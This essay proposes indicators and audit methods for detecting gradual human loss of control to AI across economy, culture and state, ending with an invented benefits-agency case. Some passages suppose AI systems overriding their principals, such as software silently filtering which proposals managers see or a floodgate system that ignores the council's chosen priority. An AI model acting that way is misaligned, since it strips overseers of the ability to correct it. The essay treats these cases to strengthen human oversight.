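Economists usually divide national income between labour and capital. Kulveit and colleagues want a separate category for AI, to show its share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) explains that no single existing figure measures this share, because the data are spread across separate statistics on investment, firms' use of AI, robots, electricity and jobs. Corporate investment in AI was $252.3 billion in 2024, for example, but that figure doesn't measure the value of the work AI did.

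Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide how to value that work. Suppose an insurer pays 1,000 claims clerks 50 million a year, then replaces them with an AI system that costs 2 million. AI contributes 2 million if its work is valued at what the insurer pays for it, or 50 million if it is valued at the wages it replaced. If competition then halves the system's price, AI's share of GDP falls under the first method, although AI still does all the work. The second method avoids this problem, but it becomes guesswork once nobody knows what a claims clerk would earn. A statistical office should publish both figures, and treat a rise in either as a sign of dependence on AI rather than proof that people have lost influence.

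### Labour's share of income and the tax base

Labour's share of income is easier to measure. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 per cent of American GDP and call it remarkably stable for over a century. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' narrower series, which covers businesses outside farming, fell to about 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Much of that decline came before modern AI, so a further fall wouldn't by itself show that AI was responsible.

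Labour's share of income can fall while pay rises. If an economy grows from 100 to 150 while labour's share drops from 60 to 50 per cent, total wages rise from 60 to 75. Workers are better off, but they supply a smaller share of what the economy depends on. If growth is faster, pay may suffer too. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* describes a model in which the fastest growth makes society far wealthier but harms knowledge workers' wages and job prospects.

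The share of public revenue that depends on household earnings shows how much a government would lose if people stopped working or left. In the 2025 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 9 per cent. The 84 per cent overstates dependence on earnings because individuals also pay income tax on investment income. A better indicator would separate wages from investment income and add sales taxes that people pay from their wages.

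If the share of government revenue that comes from people fell steadily, governments would have less to fear from a strike, as in the oil states. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) therefore urges governments to tax AI use early, while they still have an incentive to look after citizens. The tax could pay for good services, but it would also lower this indicator, because a larger share of revenue would come from AI.

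### Corporate decisions and unsupervised spending

To track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, an investigator would need records of who proposed each option, who analysed it and who could have rejected it. Companies rarely publish these records. An investigator who relied on minutes that list a human vote for every decision would calculate the AI share as zero, even if AI had proposed and analysed the options.

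Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions (groups able to settle a decision) are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and who belongs to them. Suppose five managers decide investments by majority vote, so that any three can approve one. If AI systems replace two of the managers, the smallest decisive coalition still has three members, but only one of them has to be human.

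These counts would miss what Moon and Boudreaux call AI agenda control. All five managers might remain in place while software chooses which three of 200 proposals they see. An auditor could check for this by showing the managers a random sample of the proposals the software rejected and recording how many they would have wanted to discuss.

Measuring unsupervised AI spending would require payment records that show whether a person approved each purchase. The closest public evidence covers only one company's product. Anthropic's March 2026 *Economic Index* report found that automated trading and market operations at least doubled as a share of traffic from businesses' own software between November 2025 and February 2026. But this category includes proposing investments and informing human traders, so the increase doesn't show how much money moved without approval.

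The amount an AI spends matters less than who can stop the spending. An investor who lets an AI manage 10 million unsupervised but can withdraw the money tomorrow has kept more control than one who approves every trade in a fund she can't leave. The indicator should record how much of the spending an owner could halt, and how quickly.

### What people watch, read and listen to

For culture, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much widely consumed content comes mainly from people. In September 2025 the music service Deezer reported that 28 per cent of new tracks delivered to it were entirely AI-generated, but that these tracks received only about 0.5 per cent of plays. Counting uploads instead of plays would therefore have greatly overstated how much AI-generated music people were hearing. Those figures are now old, and comparable data for news, video and books are scarce, partly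 because creators can hide their use of AI and much work combines human and AI contributions.

A fall in the human share would mean that people made less of the culture they consumed, but it wouldn't show that they had stopped shaping it. Davidson argues that people who still have most of the money will dominate demand, and that others will copy those who visibly flourish and avoid the habits of those who don't. This is plausible for entertainment that makes people obviously miserable, but less so for a gradual change in values, where people may no longer agree on who is flourishing.

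The number of human works could also rise while human influence falls. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but remain marginal within modern states. They also suggest tracking how common and deep people's relationships with AI are, and testing whether AI can move people emotionally or create new ideologies.

### Legislation, courts and security

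The complexity of legislation is a proxy for whether people can understand the laws they live under. Governments publish their laws, so researchers can count words, exceptions and cross-references, or estimate the schooling a reader would need. Anthropic's June 2026 *Economic Index* report uses software to make a similar estimate, and finds that Claude's answers require about one more year of education than users' questions.

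Longer laws aren't always harder to use, though. A tenancy act may grow because it spells out tenants' rights. A more direct test would be to give 500 people a short case, such as a disputed deposit, and ask them what the law entitles them to. If 70 per cent answered correctly in 2026 and 40 per cent did in 2036, the law would have become less accessible. If 90 per cent answered correctly in 2036 with AI help, people would know their rights better than before but would depend on the AI to know them.

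To track AI's role in courts, policy and security forces, governments would need to log which drafts, rulings and operational orders began with AI, and how often officials changed or refused them. Security agencies will keep much of this secret, so a parliamentary committee may have to collect it. For now, the evidence is mostly expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts, who judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors across most risks. They also put extreme centralisation of power among the five most severe risks. These judgments suggest where to start collecting data, but they don't measure how much AI decides in those areas.

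### How often people hand over whole tasks

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has the most detailed public data on delegation. A conversation counts as "directive" when a user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. According to Anthropic's January 2026 report, the directive share of conversations on its chat site rose from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 39 per cent in August, then fell to 32 per cent in November.

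"Automated" use also includes conversations where the user mostly passes back corrections. It accounted for 45 per cent of conversations in November, while 52 per cent were "augmented", meaning people learned from Claude, worked through a task with it or had it check their work. The augmented share rose slightly again in February 2026.

This doesn't establish that people are handing over less, because coding work has been moving from the chat site to Claude Code and other tools. Suppose people hold 1,000 conversations on the chat site and hand over a whole task in 400 of them. If they then take 200 of those tasks to a coding agent instead, the directive share on the chat site falls from 40 to 25 per cent, although they delegate as much as before.

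The June 2026 report, the latest in the series, instead rates how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork (Anthropic's tool for office tasks), and about two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of work. Producing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but a single instruction in Claude Code.

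The report also links usage to a survey of about 9,700 users. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and autonomy over the next year, and were more likely to think AI had made their skills more valuable. These answers measure perceived control among frequent users of one product, and Anthropic acknowledges that the data don't rule out skill erosion. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) adds that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary.

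### The trouble with counting use

The main criticism of such indicators, made in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, is that many of them don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they haven't necessarily lost anything important, and many people would be glad of the help. The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given job. Sharma and colleagues similarly hold that an individual who defers to an AI isn't inherently disempowered, and that such deference isn't inherently a problem.

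Davidson goes further and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues worry that politicians will rely on AI to advise on laws and write them, but he thinks this would be good if the AI were competent and well motivated. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He thinks decisions should be judged by whether they are good for people or are what people would have wanted. He also thinks giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests could fix many problems of oversight.

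Suppose a city council can choose whether its floodgates protect the old town or the farmland. When officials operate the gates by hand, they protect the chosen area in 80 floods out of 100. An AI system protects the old town in 99. If the council can switch the priority to the farmland and the system then protects it just as reliably, the council has more control than it had with manual operation. If the system keeps protecting the old town whatever the council decides, the council has lost control of the gates, but it will still be pleased with the results as long as it wants the old town protected.

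Davidson is right that delegation can increase effective control, but good decisions alone don't show that it has. Adults who decide for a ten-year-old hand the decisions back when the child grows up, whereas a council that gives an AI control of its floodgates has no set date for getting it back. His argument depends on the AI being aligned and staying aligned, so someone has to be able to check both.

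### AI-written code, read both ways

AI-written code is a good test of the criticism because AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies. The website The State of AI points out that a claim like "80% of our code is written by AI" describes a team's output, not how its engineers now spend their time.

Some evidence supports the empowering reading. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, and Claude made about 80 per cent of the decisions about how to build it. Among sessions that produced code, 34 per cent of those by people in software jobs ended in verified success, compared with 29 per cent for people in other jobs. A lawyer who cannot program can now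 get a program that searches contracts for missing clauses.

The study left out sessions that ran without a person taking part. These are a substantial share of use, and they are where AI is most likely to be setting its own direction. The study also counted decisions without weighing their importance. Choosing where to store patients' records may be a decision about "how", but it could matter more than ten decisions about the colour and layout of a page.

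Evidence from inside Anthropic gives the other reading more support. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. The company was also hiring for a smaller share of junior technical jobs. An employee told Anthropic's researchers that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something".

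Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80 per cent of delays in Anthropic's Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. The agents still have to wait for people, so people still have a say. But the figure also shows that a company could speed up work by asking people less often, which would give them less say.

### Telling delegation from displacement

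People delegate a task to AI when they set its goal, knowingly hand it over, understand the result and can take the task back. AI displaces them when the work continues on terms they can't choose or change. A company could report the same figure for AI-written code in either case, as these two invented companies illustrate.

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | 90% | 90% |
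| Engineers who agreed to the change, knowing its risks, and could have refused | 85% | 20% |
| Time needed to resume work without the AI | 3 weeks | 2 years |
| Sampled changes that an engineer can explain correctly | 80% | 25% |
| Projects whose goal a person set | 95% | 40% |

The first company has mostly delegated its coding, while the second has mostly been displaced from it. An auditor could check for informed consent by asking staff in confidential interviews what they knew about the system's errors and what would have happened if they had refused. A withdrawal drill would test whether the company can revoke the arrangement. To test understanding, the auditor would pick recent changes at random and ask the engineer responsible to predict what each does in an unusual case. Planting errors would show whether the engineers also notice mistakes.

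It is hardest to establish who set the goal, because a person may formally approve a goal that the AI suggested. The auditor could trace a sample of projects back to the first message that proposed them. The auditor could also have managers change the goal of a few projects halfway through, and check whether the finished software follows the new goal or the old one.

The answers also depend on whom the auditor asks. When a manager gives an AI the work she used to give three junior engineers, she has delegated it and they have been displaced. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. People a company never hires can't consent to the change or take part in the auditor's interviews. So the audit should also check how the number of people who can make decisions at the company has changed, and how the number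 of them who are new to the work has changed.

### How a loss in one domain could reach another

The links between the economy, culture and the state can spread a loss of human influence as well as correct it. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, the tobacco industry used its money for decades to sway both governments and public attitudes.

A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere, as when the state replaces lost wages with payments that people then depend on. This shift would show up in two figures taken together, the share of public revenue that comes from households and the share of household income that comes from the state. In the invented country, the first might have fallen from 80 to 5 per cent over the twenty years while the second rose from 15 to 60 per cent.

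*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spread starts with culture. In its account, distorted culture produces distorted politics, which weakens economic regulation. Weaker regulation speeds up the adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. The paper cites the effects of social media algorithms on elections and trust as evidence, but these don't show that culture comes first. Davidson expects the reverse, with people's wealth protecting their influence over culture.

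Records of timing could help show whether economic change is spreading to politics. Suppose twenty industries automate heavily in different years. If each industry's lobbying against staffing rules rises a year or two after it automates, and the rules then loosen, economic change is probably affecting politics. If instead automation and lobbying rise in every industry at once, better AI may be driving both. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some of this shared effect, because the same incentives to use AI operate in every domain.

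One suggestion is to watch AI's part in lobbying and financial regulation, where people turn one kind of power into another. American lobbyists must disclose every quarter who pays them, how much, and on which issues, so researchers can add up what AI companies spend on lobbying. The filings don't record whether AI chose which politicians to approach or wrote the arguments. A government could require lobbyists to disclose this, and could ask the same of anyone who submits comments on a proposed law.

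A high share of AI-written letters would still be ambiguous, since a tenants' group that can't afford lawyers could use AI to write its first effective submission. If AI wrote 6,000 of the 10,000 letters on a housing bill, an investigator could contact a random 200 of their supposed senders and ask what position their letter took and whether they had chosen it.

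## Reading wellbeing and control measures together

A country that collected indicators for its economy, culture and state would have dozens of figures, some improving and others getting worse. Officials should decide which changes call for action before they see the results, when nobody yet has a reason to explain a bad figure away.

### From choosing a domain to investigating a gap

The first step is to choose one domain, such as hospital care, and decide whose control to measure, for example that of patients, doctors or health ministers.

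Investigators then record welfare measures and control measures side by side, without combining them. For a hospital, the welfare measures might be survival, waiting times and patients' satisfaction. The control measures should cover whether people can influence outcomes, reverse decisions, exit and exercise oversight. *The Agentic Economy* recommends collecting data on appeal mechanisms, audit skills and documented override procedures, but its own worldwide dataset does not directly measure whether people can override automated decisions. Such data would be a reasonable start, but a hospital may have an override procedure that nobody has used for five years. Investigators therefore have to test each ability, with withdrawal drills, planted errors or testers who try to use it.

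They also need a baseline from before the AI arrived, or as soon afterwards as possible. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains that ranking countries discards information about their levels. If AI weakened patients' control equally in every country, the rankings would not show it. Comparing each hospital with its own baseline avoids this problem.

Before any results arrive, investigators should publish a warning level for each control measure and what they will do if a measure reaches it. They should also write down what evidence would make them change the measures. For example, *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026), which proposes an index of national capacity for planning around AI, lists findings that would require replacing a component of its formula or abandoning the rule that combines the components.

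If wellbeing and control then diverge, investigators should examine the divergence before concluding that control is inadequate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a similar point about the gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it. A widening gap doesn't by itself show that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may still have enough margin, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. So investigators should check the level of each control measure as well as its direction.

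### The four combinations

| Wellbeing | Control | What it could mean | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | AI serves people and leaves them in charge, or staff have learned to score well on the control measures | Whether new, unannounced tests give the same result |
| Rises | Falls | Relative disempowerment, or a trade that people chose and can undo | Whether people knew about the trade and can still reverse it |
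| Falls | Rises | People have new powers and higher expectations, or more decisions than they can cope with | Whether wellbeing recovers as people learn to use the powers |
| Falls | Falls | A general crisis, or absolute disempowerment | Whether people can still secure basic needs and freedoms |

When wellbeing falls as control rises, it is easy to mistake the change for failure. The government programme in Nussbaum's account, which left women more discontented, could be misjudged this way. But the same pattern can also be mistaken for success. A health service that makes sick people choose among forty insurers gives them more options but may make their lives worse.

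### Why one index can hide the loss

Combining wellbeing and control into a single score makes them easier to report but can hide a loss of control. Suppose the wellbeing score of a hospital's patients, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.60 to 0.95 while their control score falls by more than a third, from 0.80 to 0.50. The arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) rises from 0.700 to 0.725. The geometric mean (the square root of the two scores multiplied together) falls from 0.693 to 0.689, a drop of half a per cent that could be mistaken for chance variation.

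In 2009 a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi similarly warned against combining current wellbeing and sustainability into one number. Social Watch's *Towards a 2030 Agenda Dashboard* quotes the commission's comparison of such a number to a car meter that adds the speed to the petrol left in the tank. The sum would be useless to a driver, who needs to see each figure separately.

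The United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, education and income, shows how much a better formula can help. In 2010 UNDP replaced the index's arithmetic mean with a geometric one, so that a good score in one area would make up less easily for a bad score in another. Rodríguez, who was head of research at the office that produces the index, defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that the less a country has of something, the more an improvement in it should count. In response to critics who said the new formula made Africa look much worse, he calculated that it lowered sub-Saharan Africa's average only from 64.1 to 62.3 per cent of the world's.

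The geometric mean makes a loss harder to offset, but not impossible. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use the example of Benin, whose scores of 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income give an HDI of 0.515. If the education score fell by a quarter, Benin could keep the same HDI by raising its income score by a third. Because the income score uses logarithms, average income would have to rise from about $3,800 to about $12,800. The hospital would need a much smaller gain, since any wellbeing score above 0.96 would have turned its fall into a rise.

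Every such formula also sets an exchange rate between its components. At the hospital's original scores, a small gain in wellbeing cancels out a loss of control if the gain is three-quarters as large as the loss, but at the later scores it has to be 1.9 times as large, and nobody chose either rate. Critics of the new HDI, including the economist Martin Ravallion, complained that its exchange rate between income and years of life differed between countries by a factor of up to 17,000. Rodríguez replied that the HDI measures people's capabilities rather than the value of their lives, and that extra income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries. That is a fair defence of the HDI, but it would not help a minister explain how much control a shorter queue is worth.

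Weights have the same weakness. *On dashboards and indicators with TP2* (2026), a paper from the International Panel on Social Progress, says that they are often chosen by convention or for convenience, and gives the HDI's equal weights as the typical example. The OECD, which publishes composite indexes itself, acknowledges that users easily and often misinterpret them. *Beyond headcount and human capital* reports its components alongside its index, a sensible compromise for anyone who needs a common unit, but a reader would have to look at the components to detect lost control.

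### Floors

A floor is the lowest acceptable level for one control measure, and no gain elsewhere can make up for falling below it. An index that reports only the lowest score can rise even while control falls. If the hospital's wellbeing score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 and its control score fell from 0.80 to 0.65, the index would rise from 0.60 to 0.65. A floor of 0.70 for control would have caught the loss.

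Floors can be as arbitrary as weights, but they are easier to defend when they come from a practical need. For example, if the hospital receives 40 emergency patients a day, its staff must be able to treat at least 40 a day without the software.

### How early a warning has to come

A warning is useful only if it arrives while people can still act on it. Chin and colleagues include indicators that lag behind events, and actions that come at the wrong time, among the ways people lose control. The warning level therefore has to be some way above the floor:

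warning level = floor + (yearly decline × years needed to respond).

Suppose the hospital's staff can now treat 70 emergency patients a day without the software, and the number falls by 5 a year. A response takes three years, one to check the results and agree on a plan and two to train people. The warning level should be 40 + (5 × 3) = 55. The hospital will reach that level in three years, which leaves three more years to respond before it reaches the floor of 40. If the number fell by 10 a year, the warning level would be 70 and the hospital would have to start today. A later start may also make the response take longer, because doctors who could train the others will have retired.

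### Can society respond later?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson contrasts gradual disempowerment with an AI takeover or a coup, where it may be too late to respond once the danger is apparent. He expects powerful AI to help people respond to gradual disempowerment far more effectively than they could today, which is partly why he would wait for the problem to appear before working on it.

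This works only if the decline is slow compared with the time needed to respond, people notice it well before they reach a point of no return, and the abilities they need to respond survive it. Kulveit and colleagues have to deny at least one of these assumptions. They warn that the process may undermine society's usual means of correcting its course, but they leave open where the critical thresholds lie, so they haven't shown that people would reach one before noticing the decline.

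*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates the pessimistic case, in which governments keep moving money and experts from prevention to the latest visible crisis until human capacity falls below a threshold from which it can't recover. This takes 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and 25 to 35 with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. The model assumes that the threshold exists and borrows its parameters from other fields, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. Even if they were right, they would leave a good deal of time to respond, which fits Davidson's view. A society with 15 years left could wait ten years before starting a five-year response, provided it knew how much time it had left.

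Without measurements, a government would not know that it was losing control. AI advisers might not warn it either. A commenter on Davidson's post found it more plausible that they would fail to warn people adequately about relative disempowerment than about a threat to everyone's lives. A baseline also cannot be collected once the old staff have left. A government could accept Davidson's case for postponing remedies and still start measuring now, since measuring costs far less than the remedies and makes it safer to wait.

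### False alarms

Suppose a government tracks 20 control measures, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reaching its warning level in a given year through sampling error alone. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm each year is 64 per cent, and officials will soon learn to ignore the warnings.

If investigators have to confirm each alarm with a fresh sample, the chance of a false alarm drops to about 5 per cent. They should take the second sample within weeks, because waiting for next year's figures would take a year from the time available to respond. Requiring confirmation also means missing more real declines, since a test that detects a real decline 80 per cent of the time will detect it twice in a row only 64 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense to start a small investigation after one alarm, and to require confirmation before doing anything as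 drastic as withdrawing a system.

### Groups that averages leave out

An average can rise while some people lose nearly all their control. Suppose four districts of equal size each have a control score of 0.60, and ten years later three of them score 0.80 and the fourth scores 0.10. The average has risen to 0.625. UNDP addresses this problem with a second version of the HDI, which lowers each component according to how unequally people share it. The adjustment reduces Nepal's HDI from 0.622 to 0.437. The same method applied to the four districts shows control falling from 0.60 to 0.48.

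UNDP notes that its adjustment can't show whether the same people do badly on health, education and income, because the data come from different sources. Such overlap matters even more for control, because someone who can neither appeal nor go elsewhere has to accept whatever the system decides. The same testers should therefore attempt every route, and investigators should publish the results for each group.

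### When control measures become targets

Goodhart's law applies to control measures too. *Human empowerment in an AI society* suggests that standard measures of empowerment could help combat disempowerment if the measures are good. It also quotes an account of universities where cameras record how often students hold their heads up, and a screen beside the blackboard sometimes shows the results live. These students have a reason to look up even when they aren't listening. Similarly, an agency judged on how many callers reach an official could hire officials who answer immediately but can't change anything.

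One defence is to pair each measure with another that would expose the trick, in this case the share of justified complaints that the officials put right. Another is to replace half of the test tasks each year and keep the other half for comparison. If results improve only on the repeated tasks, staff have probably learned those tasks.

### Who produces the figures

A government may also control the office that measures its performance. In 2007 Argentina's government replaced senior staff at the national statistics institute, and over the next few years official inflation averaged about 8 per cent. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected supermarket prices from the internet and calculated that inflation was about 20 per cent. Outsiders can't check how agencies handle appeals in the same way, because agencies don't make that information public as shops do their prices.

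Independent auditors can read confidential files, plant errors and run drills, but they depend on whoever appoints and pays them, and on the agency to give them access. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets, which only a supermajority could change, for institutions that work on prevention. An audit office would be a good candidate for such a budget.

If the agency publishes its raw data, anyone can repeat the calculations, including critics whom no government would appoint. But publishing the data doesn't fix records that the agency falsified or never made, and detailed records of illness or debt may identify people even without their names. Most countries should use both auditors and published data. In a country with independent courts, auditors are probably more useful, because they can check that the records are true. Where the government controls the courts and would choose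 the auditors too, published data and outside testers may protect people better.

The OECD handbook warns that figures can be missing because of what they would show, as when rich households don't report their income, and that no statistical test can detect this. An agency with poor oversight has the most to gain from leaving out its oversight results, so auditors should treat a missing result as a warning instead of filling the gap with an average.

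The safest measurements don't pass through the organisation under examination. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced a treaty that banned one Russian missile, the SS-20, but not another that looked identical from outside. The inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from each missile, so they did not have to rely on Moscow's word. Testers provide a similar check when they apply for a public service without revealing who they are.

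### A benefits agency over five years

Suppose the invented country automates its disability benefits. The agency refuses 100,000 claims a year, some of them wrongly. An audit office with its own budget publishes the warning levels and collects a baseline before the software arrives. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Baseline | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Warning level |
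|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants satisfied | 60% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 82% | 83% | – |
| Days to a decision | 40 | 21 | 11 | 6 | 8 | 7 | – |
| Ministers' rule changes made on time | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong refusals reversed (correction rate) | 50% | 48% | 39% | 36% | 44% | 49% | 40% |
| Testers who complete a claim without the app | 95% | 91% | 80% | 72% | 88% | 92% | 75% |
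| Planted errors caught | 80% | 79% | 75% | 70% | 74% | 79% | 65% |
| Months needed to restore manual processing | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The auditors estimate the correction rate by checking 2,000 unreversed refusals a year. The estimate has a margin of error of about five points, so they set the warning level ten points below the baseline.

If the software fails, the law lets the agency keep paying everyone last month's amount for up to a year, so the agency must be able to restore manual processing within 12 months. The auditors expect the time needed to restore it to grow by at most four months a year, and they allow 1.5 years for a response. Since a longer time is worse, the warning level is below the legal limit, at 12 − (4 × 1.5) = 6 months.

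At the end of year 2, both control measures reach their warning levels, while satisfaction has risen by 18 points. An index that averaged satisfaction and the correction rate would not have shown the problem, because their arithmetic mean has risen from 0.550 to 0.585 and even their geometric mean has risen slightly, from 0.548 to 0.552.

The auditors take a second sample within a month and get a correction rate of 38 per cent, so the fall is probably real. However, the agency can fairly answer that its software makes fewer mistakes than the old staff did. Wrong refusals have fallen from 10,000 a year to 8,000, so the number left uncorrected has fallen slightly, from 5,000 to 4,880.

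The auditors then split the figures by group. During year 2 the agency moved appeals into a phone app. The correction rate has fallen from 50 to 45 per cent among people who use the app, and from 50 to 15 per cent among those who don't. People who don't use the app make up a fifth of those wrongly refused. Uncorrected refusals in this group have risen from 1,000 to 1,360 a year, although the software makes fewer mistakes about them too.

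Ministers can still change the agency's rules, as the third row of the table shows, so only the claimants have lost control. That makes the remedy fairly quick. Ministers order the agency to open a telephone line staffed by officials who can reverse decisions, and to train caseworkers who will process some claims by hand every month. The figures get worse for another year during the training, and a third measure passes its warning level. Without the training, the time needed to restore manual processing could have reached 12 months halfway through year 4, when the new caseworkers are ready.

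Under the reform, decisions take eight days in year 4 instead of six, and satisfaction falls by two points. A minister who saw only the first two rows of the table would conclude that the reform was a mistake and might cancel it. By year 5 the agency would need five months to restore manual processing, up from one month before automation. Ministers may accept that in return for deciding claims in a week instead of 40 days, but it leaves only one month before the next warning, so the auditors should test again how long restoring manual processing takes before the next annual round.
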